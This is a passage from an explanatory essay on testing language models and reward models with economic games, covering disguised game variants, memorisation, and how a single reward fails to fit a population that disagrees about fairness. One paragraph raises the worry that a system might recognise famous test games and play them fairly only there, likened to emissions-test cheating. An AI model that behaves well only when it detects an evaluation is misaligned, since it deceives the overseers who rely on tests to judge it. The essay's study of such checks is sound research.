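*Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) separates these possibilities by running each game in four versions. The first is the standard game. The second has a new cover story and new names for the actions but the same payoffs, and the third also shifts the numbers. In the fourth, the payoffs change so that they no longer favor the familiar answer. Suppose a rejection gives both players $5 instead of nothing. A selfish responder should now reject an offer of $4 out of $10, and so should one who dislikes inequality. A model that accepts because people usually accept 40 percent is repeating the familiar answer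 instead of responding to the new payoffs.

In the ultimatum game, the same model plays both roles, so a model that always offers half would never face a low offer as a responder. Every responder therefore also received a fixed series of offers, from 10 to 50 points.

*Measuring Behavior Portability in Large Language Models* (2026) fits a simple formula to a model's choices under several descriptions of a decision, then uses the formula to predict choices under a description that it left out. It compares these predictions with those of a formula fitted directly to the omitted description. If both predict equally well, the relation between payoffs and choices doesn't depend much on the wording. But people react to wording, as they did to "boost" and "steal", so a model that ignored it completely wouldn't behave like them.

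Chen and colleagues worry that a company might add a layer that recognizes famous games and plays them fairly, much as carmakers used devices to cheat on emissions tests. To prevent this, they would keep the test's payoffs and descriptions secret and draw them from a very large set. They also note that fair play that never varies with the payoffs is a warning sign, and GPT-4o's choices barely changed with the payoffs.

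New games reduce the problem but don't remove it. A model may still recognize an ultimatum game presented as dividing a fishing catch, because training text contains many disguised versions too. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies* includes a separate check of whether a model can name the game from its instructions. A reward model only produces a score, so a tester can't ask it to name the game and has to rely on changes to the game instead.

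New games also lack forty years of human results. When a rejection gives both players $5, it's fairly safe to assume that most people would turn down an offer of $4. If a rejection gave the responder $3 and the proposer nothing, a selfish responder would accept $4, but an angry one might not. Only a new experiment could show how many people would reject it. Manning and Horton had to run such an experiment for their new games.

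Recall can be useful. Someone who has read that people reject low offers can use that knowledge in a salary negotiation. Recall becomes a problem when a model applies such knowledge where the other side can't refuse, as Phi 4 did in the dictator game.

### Whose idea of fairness?

A reward model gives each response one score, but people who disagree about fairness would score the same response differently. *The Fundamental Properties, Stability and Predictive Power of Distributional Preferences* (Fehr, Epper and Senn, 2023) studied this disagreement in four data sets covering 1,731 people in Switzerland. Participants could pay to raise another person's payoff in some choices and to lower it in others. An algorithm that made no assumptions about their motives sorted them into three types. Between 45 and 53 percent were inequality averse, 30 to 42 percent were altruists who helped the poor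 but wouldn't harm the rich, and 10 to 24 percent were mostly selfish.

Suppose a population is 50 percent inequality-averse, 35 percent altruistic and 15 percent selfish. Its members compare three outcomes, written as (own, other): (5, 5), (5, 9) and (7, 2). The inequality-averse people and the altruists follow their respective rewards from the earlier example without random errors, and the selfish people split evenly between outcomes that give them the same payoff. The last column shows the Bradley–Terry scores that best fit the choices when each pair is compared equally often.

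| Comparison | Who prefers the first outcome | Actual share | Share implied by the best single reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 5) or (5, 9) | Inequality averse, half the selfish | 57.5% | 72% |
| (5, 5) or (7, 2) | Inequality averse, altruists | 85% | 71% |
| (5, 9) or (7, 2) | Altruists | 35% | 49% |

The single reward misses every share by about 14 points, and more data wouldn't help. To fit the first two rows exactly, it would have to predict that 81 percent of people prefer (5, 9) to (7, 2), when only 35 percent do. A reward model could avoid the error if the prompt revealed which type of person was choosing, but prompts usually don't.

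Training a policy makes the disagreement even less visible. If the base model recommends each outcome equally often and β is 3, the trained policy recommends (5, 5) about 88 percent of the time, which is close to always recommending the most common answer. A policy that matched the distribution of people's first choices would recommend (5, 5) 50 percent of the time, (5, 9) 35 percent of the time and (7, 2) 15 percent of the time.

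Whether a model should reproduce the spread of people's choices depends on its purpose. An economist simulating a population needs the spread, because even a minority who reject low offers can make selfish proposers generous. A user who wants advice doesn't need a model that picks an ethic at random. With these shares, random advice would match the user's own first choice about 40 percent of the time, and always recommending (5, 5) would match it 50 percent of the time. An adviser could do better than either by asking what the user cares about or explaining how the options differ.

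The best reply to this objection is that the people who disagree fall into a few types. Fehr and colleagues estimated two parameters for each type and predicted 66.5 to 72.5 percent of choices in new situations, about as well as when they estimated separate parameters for every person. A single set of parameters for everyone did worse. A flexible machine-learning method reproduced at least 96.8 percent of the choices it was trained on but predicted no more than 33 percent of the new ones. A developer might therefore need only three rewards, one for each type, rather than a single reward for everyone or a separate one for each person.

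However, the three types may not be the same everywhere. Fehr and colleagues mention an earlier student sample with strong altruists, moderate altruists and people who dislike having less than others. Knowing the size of each group also doesn't settle whose view should prevail when a chatbot advises an altruist about money that a selfish stranger has earned.

### What the games can still test

Each objection rules out a conclusion that a developer might have wanted to draw from a game, but leaves a narrower one.

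| Objection | What a game can't establish | What it can still test |
|---|---|---|
| Games predict individual conduct poorly | How much people will give outside the laboratory | Whether scores move in the right direction when a condition changes |
| People's behavior may not be worth copying | That any difference from people is a failure | Whether the model meets a standard chosen beforehand |
| The model may remember the game | That a fair answer in a famous game reflects fairness | Whether the answer holds under a new description and adapts to new payoffs |
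| People disagree | That the commonest answer is the correct one | Whether the model predicts how many people choose each answer |

The experiment in which students brought their own $5 to the ultimatum game can meet all four conditions. A tester could disguise it as two flatmates dividing the proceeds of a yard sale, with and without a contribution from the one who must accept or refuse. She would decide beforehand to judge the reward model against what people do, and ask new participants to make the same choices for real money. If far more of them refused a low offer when their own money was at stake, but the model favored "accept" by the same margin in every version, none of the four objections would excuse the model's failure to reflect that difference.
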